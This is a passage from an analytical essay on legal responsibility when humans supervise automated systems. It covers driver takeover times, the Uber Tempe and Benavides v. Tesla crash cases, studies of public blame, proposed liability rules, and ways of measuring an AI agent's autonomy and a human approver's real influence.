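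A driver who has touched the brake hasn't yet avoided anything. The warning therefore has to be longer than the takeover time, and researchers have tested how much longer. These are four of the experiments in the review:

| Speed | Warnings tested | Typical takeover time | Warning the researchers recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 seconds | 2.1 and 2.9 seconds | At least 7 seconds |
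| 100 km/h | 10 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 seconds | 1.8 seconds for both | 7 seconds |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds | 2.1 to 3.5 seconds | 15 seconds |

Liang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond and that the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds, counting only the experiments that reported both numbers. In eight of the review's eleven examples, the researchers recommended the longest warning they had tested, or a longer one. This suggests that many of the experiments didn't test long enough warnings to find out how much time drivers need.

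Average response times also don't show how slow some drivers are. In the experiment at 100 km/h, which gave drivers a 10-second warning, the fastest person responded in 1.4 seconds and the slowest in 6.7, which left the slowest 3.3 seconds to deal with the danger. A separate study found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after their first response to keep collisions below the limit its researchers had set. By that measure, the warning was too short for the slowest driver, who wasn't necessarily careless.

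Giving everyone a very long warning doesn't fully solve the problem, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver needs and adjust the warning to match. This technology is still immature, and much of the evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

The research gives a fairly clear reason not to blame a level 3 driver for a crash two seconds after the alarm. It offers less guidance on level 2, where there may be no alarm. The evidence on attention suggests that many level 2 drivers will have to take back control after their attention has lapsed, even though they agreed to keep watching and so arguably should never be in that position.

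### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed as a safety driver, sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across an unlit stretch of road. Legal scholar Marchant (2020) writes that the car's lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, reportedly detected Herzberg six seconds before the crash. That was early enough to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking system. Vasquez was looking at a phone, and the car struck and killed Herzberg.

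Marchant thinks an ordinary car would probably have hit Herzberg too, because its driver would not have seen her in time. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Board gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

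The consequences for Vasquez and Uber were very different. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks for an undisclosed sum, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez, its employee, was charged with negligent homicide and spent almost three years facing possible prison time before pleading guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and receiving three years of supervised probation.

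JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), a commentary by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, points out that Uber described the car as level 4 but gave Vasquez the same job as the driver of a level 2 Tesla. A finished level 4 car needs nobody to watch it, but this one was still being tested. A rule based only on the car's official level would have excused Vasquez completely, which can't be right for someone whose whole job was to watch the road.

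Uber was both developer and deployer. It decided how many people to put in the car, whether the car could brake automatically, and how closely to check that its operators were awake and looking ahead. Vasquez controlled only where to look and when to brake. The law punished Vasquez's failure much more visibly than Uber's.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern. An operator with little control takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash often emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to how automation had left them with less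 practice at flying by hand before they suddenly had to do it.

Vasquez fits the description only in part. Vasquez had real control through the brake pedal and chose to look at a phone, and therefore deserved some blame. But Uber knew, or should have known, that a person alone in a car that usually drives well will eventually stop watching. It could have prepared for this by keeping the second operator or leaving the automatic brakes on. The complaint about a moral crumple zone is strongest here when it concerns Uber's share of the blame, since Vasquez's guilt doesn't excuse Uber's decisions.

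Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, urged Congress to avoid "blaming human drivers for crashes initiated by technology faults". Read literally, this would excuse too many people, because a safety driver's job is to catch such faults. A better test is whether the person could reasonably have been expected to catch the fault, given how the company had set up the job.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

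In the Tempe case, the company avoided the heaviest consequences. In 2025, a Florida jury reached a different result in a civil case about an ordinary customer's car.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, running a stop sign and a red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

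McGee settled with the victims separately, and they took Tesla to trial. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla had instructed drivers to stay attentive. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't suited to and had advertised it in a way that encouraged them to trust it too much.

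Tesla's argument had worked before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial about a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, had never agreed to rely on Autopilot or to supervise it. Before the trial in their case, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

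According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the jury found Tesla 33% at fault in August 2025, which left 67% with McGee. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

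| | Share of fault | Share of the $129 million loss | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | About $43 million | $200 million |

The division of fault matters to victims because, in Florida, each wrongdoer generally pays only its own percentage of the loss. Very few drivers could cover McGee's $86 million share, even with insurance. Each percentage point of fault that a jury moves from the manufacturer to the driver is therefore likely to reduce what the victims receive, unless punitive damages make up for it.

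In February 2026, the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the federal appeals court to cancel the award or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap would reduce them from $200 million to roughly $129 million. 凤凰网 reports that the attorneys general argue that huge punitive awards discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still pending then, so the verdict may be changed or overturned.

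Even so, the verdict is hard to reconcile with the idea that a level 2 label leaves all responsibility with the driver. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, had already argued that manufacturers were probably wrong to claim this, about both existing law and what the law should be. They have worked hard to persuade the public to trust their systems, so it seems unreasonable for them to blame a driver's trust entirely on the driver.

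### Whom people blame

The Florida jury blamed the driver more than the manufacturer, and experiments suggest that most people would. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other able to step in. Almost 5,000 people took part, according to *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

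When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people put more blame on the one that made it. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Mistakes by both are common in real crashes at level 2, because the system fails to brake and then the driver does too. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than relying on courts.

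People might be harsh on drivers because they don't realise how hard supervision is. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether drawing attention to the driver's state would change how harshly people judged the driver. They gave each of 250 people with driving licences one of five stories. In every story, the car had driven itself well for a long time, then suddenly signalled for the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed.

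The stories differed in what the driver had been doing. One driver was paying full attention. Two were distracted for a few seconds, by choosing a podcast or starting to think about dinner. Two were distracted for longer, one by reading the news and the other by daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, on scales from 0 to 100.

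Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware and less able to take over, but still held them somewhat more responsible than the attentive driver. Responsibility did not clearly differ between drivers who had chosen to read the news and those who had drifted into a daydream. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points lower than the driver's and the car's about 65 points lower, and neither rose when the driver was less able to act.

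The 250 participants were young, with a median age of 25, and about 200 of them had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. Beckers and colleagues also asked about responsibility in general, so some answers may have been about the driver's duties or legal position rather than blame. Nobody told the participants what research has found about human attention, and they might have answered differently if an expert had explained it, as experts often do for jurors.

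Beckers and colleagues also summarise earlier studies that vary the level of automation. When a fully autonomous car has no steering wheel, pedals or override button, people shift responsibility from the person inside to the car or its manufacturer. But if the person could have overridden the automation, people hold that person about as responsible as the driver of an ordinary car. Public opinion therefore looks more like a threshold than a gradual decline in the person's responsibility as automation increases. An override button may be enough to keep the blame on the driver, even if the driver has no realistic chance of using it in time.

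### Are they right?

None of this shows whom people ought to blame. Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should never exceed the driver's control over the car at the moment of the crash, and conclude that their participants judged drivers too harshly. Because this argument considers only control at that moment, it ignores earlier choices.

Many participants mentioned such choices, writing that the driver had decided to use the system, knew or should have known that it might fail, and had a duty to keep watching. This is a good argument about the driver who read the news for several minutes. That driver could easily have avoided the crash by not reading, so it's misleading to say that they couldn't reasonably have done so.

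It works much less well for the other drivers. People don't decide to daydream, and they can't keep their minds from wandering for an hour by resolving to. The attentive driver did everything right but ran out of time. Blaming these drivers because they chose to buy the car would mean blaming every owner for every failure, however carefully they supervise. The participants' mistake was to treat the driver who read the news and the one who daydreamed alike, when only the first had a reasonable alternative.

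The manufacturer's choices deserve the same attention as the driver's. A manufacturer can collect data from thousands of its cars, so it knows far more than its customers about how people behave in them. If it knows that many drivers stop watching the road after twenty minutes and keeps selling the system without a good way to detect this, it has made that choice with better information than its drivers had.

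### Rules for shared driving

To turn these distinctions into law, Widen and Koopman propose treating the automated system as a "computer driver" that can be negligent. A court would find the computer driver negligent if an attentive, sober human would have avoided the crash in the same circumstances. The manufacturer would then be responsible, as Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. The victim wouldn't have to find the fault in the software, which could take years and a great deal of money.

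To decide when the person in the car should share responsibility, Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. The Tempe crash would come under testing and the Key Largo crash under supervisory. The mode depends on what the person is supposed to be doing at the time, which avoids the odd result that a test driver bears no responsibility because the car is "level 4".

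Two of their rules are particularly relevant to supervision. The car must monitor its driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know they should. A driver who sees the car heading for a pedestrian can't do nothing and leave the manufacturer liable. But a manufacturer that never checked whether the driver was watching can't easily put all the blame on the driver's inattention. Koopman elsewhere suggests asking after such a crash whether the monitoring system detected that the driver wasn't attentive enough and, if it did, whether the car responded by slowing down or stopping safely.

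*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes a model statute that sets a period after the car asks the human to take over during which the human can't be at fault as a matter of law. This resembles the British transition demand, but it applies to compensation as well. It also gives both sides a clear rule, so a driver who crashes one second after the alarm doesn't need an expert to testify about reaction times.

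The difficulty is deciding how long this period should be. The United Nations regulation that many countries use for automated lane-keeping gives drivers 10 seconds, and Widen and Koopman themselves ask in JURIST whether a reasonable driver might sometimes need more. Research on takeover times suggests some would. A sensible law could treat the period as a minimum, so the driver is always safe from blame within it and a court considers the circumstances once it ends.

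Widen and Koopman don't want to protect drivers at the victims' expense. They warn that if the law leaves these questions vague, everyone involved could use the complexity of shared driving to avoid liability, and an injured person might recover nothing. Their proposal is stricter on manufacturers than current American law, and manufacturers would probably object that it makes them answer for drivers who misuse their cars. The driver's duty to intervene partly meets that objection.

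### What happened to Mercedes-Benz's promise

In 2022, Mercedes-Benz seemed willing to accept this kind of responsibility. It said that it would take legal responsibility if a fault in Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, caused an accident. Hope (2022), in *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System*, reports that the driver would be responsible instead if they failed in their duty of care, for instance by ignoring a request to take over.

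Mercedes-Benz's later account, *Legal framework*, last updated in May 2024, is more cautious. It says that liability in Germany depends on the individual case and can fall on the driver, the vehicle's keeper or the manufacturer, which may have to pay for a defect in its product. The company notes that the same is true of ordinary cars. A manufacturer that accepts liability for defects is therefore promising little more than the law already requires, although telling customers that they could look away from the road was still useful.

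Koopman told Congress in 2023 that one company was about to let drivers play video games on the dashboard but would not commit to being responsible if they crashed while playing. The text of his testimony doesn't name the company, but his description fits Mercedes-Benz, which was then preparing to launch Drive Pilot in the United States. The 2022 headlines might have led drivers to expect that the company would accept responsibility.

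Few drivers ever had the chance to use Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system. In the United States, it worked only in parts of California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles an hour. In Germany, the limit eventually rose to 95 kilometres an hour, still slow for an autobahn. S&P Global (2026) describes level 3 systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000, regularly switched themselves off and disappointed customers. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class and that BMW is dropping its level 3 system this year.

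Mercedes-Benz has replaced it with a more versatile level 2 system that can drive from one address to another through city traffic. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California will get the new system in December 2026, and owners in the rest of the country in spring 2027. In Germany, drivers will soon be able to take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 kilometres an hour, but they must stay attentive, according to Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn*.

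The new system does more of the driving, in more places and at higher speeds, yet the driver has to answer for more of it. There are good technical reasons for the lower level. WardsAuto notes that the new system lacks the backup steering, braking and power that level 3 requires, and the company says it is working on a faster level 3 system. But the episode shows how easily a manufacturer can return responsibility to the driver by choosing a different level. In the extreme version, which Koopman calls the "Level 2 loophole", a company keeps a person nominally in charge of a nearly driverless car to avoid the rules for autonomous vehicles.

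### The clerk who approves refunds

A retailer can do something similar by naming a clerk to approve its refund agent's large payments. This puts the agent at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the clerk can now stop any of those payments. If something goes wrong, the retailer can point to the clerk's name in the log. The experiments suggest that many people would accept this explanation, because the clerk could have pressed "reject".

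Whether they should accept it depends on the job the retailer has given the clerk. Suppose the agent sends the clerk 600 payments in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. Three of the 600 are wrong, so the clerk sees about 200 correct payments for every bad one, much like the driver who has passed hundreds of stop signs without trouble. If checking a payment properly takes three minutes, the clerk can check only 160 a day. The retailer could have worked this out before anyone lost money, so it can't fairly say that the clerk should have been more careful when a bad payment gets through.

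The evidence from cars applies only partly to the clerk. A driver has to understand the situation while the car is moving, but a clerk can usually leave a refund until the afternoon. Takeover times are therefore mostly irrelevant to the clerk, and boredom and misplaced trust matter more. This makes the retailer's position harder to defend than a carmaker's, because the retailer can give its supervisor more time by slowing the queue. It could also ask for approval less often. A clerk who carefully checks the 160 riskiest payments may well prevent more harm than one who clicks through all 600.

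The retailer can also test whether the approvals work. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The retailer could likewise add ten bad payments to the queue each month. If the clerk catches nine, the approval step is a real safeguard, but if the clerk catches only two, the agent is close to running unsupervised, whatever its official level, and the retailer shouldn't keep relying on the clerk. This test is the equivalent of Widen and Koopman's rule that the car must monitor its driver.

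A clerk can still deserve blame. If the clerk has enough time, can see the relevant records, and can reject payments without getting into trouble, but approves an obvious fraud while watching a film, the clerk has been careless in much the same way as Vasquez. The retailer may also be to blame if it never checked. As with the careless software company, one party's guilt doesn't reduce the other's.

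Naming an approver does little to protect the retailer from the customer's claim. If the clerk was careless, the retailer is vicariously liable for the mistake. If the clerk wasn't careless because nobody could have done the job properly, the customer can argue that the retailer was negligent to design it that way. The clerk has more to lose from being named. The retailer can discipline or dismiss the person named in the log, and the Tempe case suggests that if prosecutors get involved, they may find it easier to charge the employee than the company.

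## Can autonomy be measured well enough to carry legal consequences?

When a retailer's clerk approves 600 of its refund agent's payments a day, the agent is officially at level 4 but nearly unsupervised in practice. If the law treated level 4 and level 5 deployers differently, a court would have to decide which level applied and how to establish it.

The law already attaches consequences to some measurements. In many countries, it is a crime to drive with more than a certain concentration of alcohol in the blood. This measurement is relevant because drivers with more alcohol in their blood are more likely to crash. Two laboratories that test the same sample will get nearly the same result. The result is hard to manipulate, because a driver can't lower it with paperwork. A court can establish the concentration after the event if the police took a sample soon enough.

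An autonomy level would have to meet the same four requirements. To be relevant, it would have to reflect something that bears on the deployer's responsibility, such as how much control the deployer kept or how much risk it took with other people's money. Measuring only how clever the software was wouldn't be enough. Manipulation is a bigger worry in court than in research, because once money depends on the level, every company involved has a reason to prefer a particular one.

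### What a driving level rests on

SAE International's six levels of driving automation are the best-known scale of this kind. Under the standard, the manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on measurements of the car.

Suppose two cars drive themselves along the same motorway for an hour without a mistake. One is level 2 because its manufacturer designed the system for a driver who watches the road throughout. The other is level 3 because its system is designed to let the driver read a book until the car sounds an alarm. A passenger couldn't tell which was which. An assessor would have to read each manufacturer's own design documents and owner's manual.

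A manufacturer that claimed level 3 for an ordinary level 2 system would be making a false claim, because a level 3 car must detect situations it can't handle and warn the driver in time, which takes extra engineering. But a manufacturer can claim a lower level than its system is capable of. This is the idea behind Koopman's "Level 2 loophole", and it gives manufacturers an easy way to avoid any responsibility that begins at level 3.

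Assessors who copy the level a manufacturer declares will agree perfectly, but their agreement shows only what the manufacturer declared. People do less well when they have to work out for themselves what the levels cover, as the British Law Commissions found when they consulted specialists. The level can also be a poor guide to how duties were divided between the driver and the system. Uber's test car in Tempe was officially at level 4, but its safety driver had the duties of a level 2 driver.

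Proof is much easier in driving, because a car can record when its automated system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. A court can use those records to find out who was supposed to be watching at the moment of a crash. The availability of this evidence may be why the more successful laws rely so little on the autonomy level. In Britain, the government decides whether a feature counts as self-driving, and the German rule on damages requires a court to establish only whether the automated system was in use.

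### A military objection to levels

The American armed forces had worked with autonomy levels for a long time before anyone applied them to AI agents. A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many of the Defense Department's own studies of these levels, and its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department abandon them.

The Defense Science Board task force objected partly because levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought that levels wrongly suggest a vehicle can run at one fixed level for an entire mission. A drone may fly itself to an area, then need close human direction there. The task force concluded that a system can also be at more than one level at the same time. For example, a drone might steer without help while a person decides what its camera should look at.

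The refund agent has the same problem. It might read messages and look up orders without supervision, need a clerk's approval for payments above $200, and leave all injury complaints to a person. Those tasks could put it at level 5, level 4 or level 1, and an average would describe none of them correctly.

Rating each task separately, and using only the rating for the task that went wrong, would help in simple cases, but many losses involve several tasks. If the agent accepts a forged delivery notice by itself and then sends the payment to a clerk for approval, and the clerk approves it based on the agent's summary, the mistake began in a level 5 task and passed through a level 4 one, so each side in a lawsuit could rely on a different rating.

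The task force was concerned with designing and buying drones, not with liability, and it wanted the military to use more autonomy. Its complaint that levels focus too much on the computer applies less to Feng and colleagues' scale, which describes the user's role. Instead of levels, the task force proposed that designers record which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, and how this division changes during a mission and between ranks. It warned that designers who make these choices without noticing can cause failures that people later attribute to "human error". Such a record would be useful in court, although it wouldn't assign the system a level.

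### Reading the code

One way to assess an agent's autonomy without relying on the company's description is to read its code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* with ten applications built on AutoGen, a free software framework for creating agents. Without running the agents, they looked for particular settings in the code that connects the language model to its tools and users.

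They rated each of five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern the agent's impact: what actions it can take, and whether its environment limits it, for instance by isolating it from the computer it runs on. The other three concern oversight: how freely the agents in a system interact with each other, how often they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

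| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between agents | Fixed in advance | No set end | 0.67 |
| Consulting a person | Always | Never | 0.65 |
| Surroundings | Limited access to the internet and computer | Full access to both | 0.60 |
| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |

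Three researchers scored each application, which makes this a rare case where one can check whether assessors agree. They used Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters would agree half the time by chance, the overall kappa of 0.64 would mean that they actually agreed 82% of the time, and the kappa of 0.30 for actions would mean 65%.

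An agreement rate of 82% is respectable for a first attempt, but it is well below what laboratories achieve with blood samples. The raters agreed least about what the agent could do, which is unfortunate because that strongly affects how much damage is possible. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or a second framework to an application, so the relevant code may not be where a rater expects it. Experts hired by opposing sides in a lawsuit would probably agree less than these raters, who were researchers with shared criteria and nothing to gain from the result.

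How often the agent consults a person is the attribute that matters most for a deployer, and a kappa of 0.65 for agreement between raters on it is fairly encouraging. AutoGen has a setting that lets the agent ask for input after every step ("always"), only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score. But an agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply, so a person who never responded might count as consulted.

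The code also doesn't settle which agent should count as more autonomous. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click has less autonomy than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. The answer depends on what each agent does between approvals, because a single bank transfer may matter more than many clicks.

Code inspection appeals to courts largely because the evidence can survive. If the retailer kept the version of the program that was running on the night of the loss, an expert can read it two years later. Otherwise, the expert can read only the current version, which the retailer may have changed since the loss.

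### How much help does the agent need?

Feng and colleagues think that code inspection misses too much of what happens between an agent and its user. They propose a test they call an assisted evaluation. An assessor chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, and if it passes this time, it is at level 4. The user's involvement increases in each round until the agent passes.

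Suppose the retailer's pass mark is 95% of refund requests handled correctly. The agent gets 91% right alone and 96% with approvals, so it is at level 4. If the pass mark were 90%, the same agent would be at level 5. The choice of tasks can also change the level, because an agent that handles broken lamps well may do badly with forged courier notices. Whoever chooses the pass mark and the tasks therefore has considerable influence over the level. Feng and colleagues present this method as a sketch, with no results, so nobody yet knows how often two assessors would agree on the level.

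A deeper problem is that the test measures how much help an agent needs, while a deployer's responsibility depends more on how much help the agent gets. The retailer can switch off approvals for an agent that needs them, or keep a clerk for one that doesn't. If the software company releases a better model, the agent's tested level may rise from 4 to 5 even though the clerk still approves the same payments. This is surprising because the paper's main point is that autonomy is separate from capability, yet the level its test assigns depends on capability.

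The test would still be useful if a court compared its result with how the retailer ran the agent. A retailer that ran the agent without approvals, knowing the agent needed them to reach 95%, took an avoidable risk. If the agent had passed without them, dropping the approvals would look much more reasonable. The level alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since both retailers ran their agents at level 5.

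Feng and colleagues would build the test into a system of "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit its agent to an independent body, along with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. This would be harder to manipulate than a level the developer declared itself. But a certificate covers one combination of model, tools and surroundings. If the retailer connects the agent to a new database, the certificate may no longer be valid, and the developer would then have to apply again, though perhaps through a quicker procedure for small changes. Retailers make such changes often, and the developer may not know about them.

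### Four numbers instead of one

A scale that counts only supervision leaves out how much harm an agent can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore score autonomy as one of four separate dimensions. The others are efficacy, how complex the agent's goals are, and generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can handle. Each runs from 0 to 5. They applied the scheme to four systems, two of which are language models that are now long out of date:

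| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go, while Claude could operate a computer. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat their deployers alike. The four scores together are more relevant to responsibility than any single level.

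They are also harder to use. With six grades on each dimension, there are 1,296 possible profiles, and the scheme doesn't include a way to combine the grades. A legislature would have to decide how much each dimension counts, such as whether a retailer would owe more for an agent with high autonomy and low efficacy or for one with low autonomy and high efficacy.

Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with the kind of surroundings they are. An agent with complete control of a simulated world scores 3, and so does one with slight influence over physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call such scores a rough guide, but deciding compensation would require more precision, since the second agent could injure someone. The categories are also difficult to apply to the refund agent. Surroundings are "mediated" if the agent can affect the real world only through people,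 and "physical" if it handles tangible objects directly. A bank transfer that the agent makes on its own fits neither description. Two sensible assessors might well score the agent differently, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned their own scores without testing whether others would agree.

They also note that profiles change when people give a model new tools or use it in a different setting. So the software company couldn't supply a single profile with its product. The retailer would need a profile for its own installation, and a new one after each important change.

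### Watching agents at work

Code and laboratory tests describe what an agent might do. Records of its actual work should be better evidence of how much supervision it gets. The survey *Defining AI Agents* includes a simple measure based on such records, the human intervention rate. If a supervisor has to step in on 30 of 10,000 refund requests, for example by rejecting or reversing a payment, the rate is 0.3%.

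Two assessors using the same log and definition will get the same figure, and a court can calculate it years later, but the figure is hard to interpret. A rate of 0.3% might mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that the clerk rarely checks the payments. If the retailer trains the clerk properly and the rate rises to 0.9%, the agent may seem less autonomous, although its permissions haven't changed. The retailer could also raise the rate deliberately by telling the clerk to reject a few harmless payments each day.

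The survey found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These have much the same weakness as Feng and colleagues' test, because they show what an agent can do on its own but not whether people actually let it work that way.

Anthropic has studied actual use on a much larger scale than any outside assessor could. One of its measures was how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Time without interruption is an imperfect measure of autonomy because it also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic sells a mode that makes one of its models produce text 2.5 times faster, so a job that took 50 minutes might take 20 with the same supervision.

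Anthropic's other data on Claude Code are also hard to reduce to one number. Experienced users use automatic approval more than less experienced users do, which suggests more autonomy, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests less. The agent itself stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. An agent's autonomy in practice can therefore vary from task to task even when no one changes a setting.

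Anthropic had Claude read about a million actions by other companies' agents and score each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records at users' request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A law that made deployers more responsible as autonomy rose would therefore place more responsibility on the deployer for sending the reminders than for retrieving the medical records, even though the reminders scored lower for risk.

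Anthropic considers these scores useful for comparing actions but not exact, and it gave Claude no fixed criteria for each number. Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved in an action, but that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. So the estimate that 73% of actions had some human involvement is probably too high. A court that relied on this method would tend to credit deployers with supervision that never took place.

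A measure of autonomy might also miss supervision that took place. Anthropic can't see what its customers do with an agent's output, so a payment that looks automatic might be waiting for a clerk to review it. Anthropic also can't reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same job. If the model's supplier can't establish how closely a retailer supervised its agent, the evidence will have to come from the retailer, which has the most to gain from a favourable answer.

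### How much difference does the person make?

Another approach is to measure how much the supervisor affects the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) does this with entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 for an outcome that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the final outcome. In the simple case where the person makes the final decision, the person's share of causal responsibility is

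Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the machine's recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The person's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation makes no difference, because all of it remains.

Suppose the refund agent recommends paying half of all claims and refusing the other half, and a clerk decides. The clerk overrides 10% of the recommendations of each kind. Half of the customers still get their money in the end, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the agent's recommendation, there is a 10% chance that the outcome will be different:

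H(Z | Y) = −0.1 × log₂(0.1) − 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47

The clerk's share is therefore about 47%. The same calculation for other clerks gives these results:

| Recommendations the clerk overrides | H(Z \| Y), in bits | Clerk's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 50%, in effect by tossing a coin | 1 | 100% |

All four clerks have the same job, the same power to refuse, and the same official autonomy level, but their influence ranges from none to total.

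Douer and Meyer applied the full model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless lookalikes and leaves an operator to decide whether to fire. If the machine is, by a technical measure, more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. If it is three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a sensible operator will nearly always follow the machine. The share rises again when the operator's priorities are very different from those of the machine's designers, for example if the operator is far more worried about hitting a civilian.

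If one ignores the time available, the model also gives the same share whether the operator must approve each shot or only has a chance to stop it. Many autonomy scales, including the OECD scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*, put these two arrangements at different levels. The research on drivers shows that time matters in practice, but the model's result is still a good reason to doubt that an extra approval step always changes much.

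These calculations assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is, and a system that doesn't change. Real people are not always so rational or well informed. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test in which the model helped to predict both how people behaved and how responsible they felt, once it allowed for some systematic biases.

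The measure gives odd results as a guide to blame. The clerk who tosses a coin gets the highest score but is the worst at the job. A clerk who carefully checks every claim and finds that the agent is always right gets the same zero as one who approves everything unread. The retailer could also raise its clerk's share from zero to 47%, without helping anybody, by having the clerk reverse one decision in ten at random.

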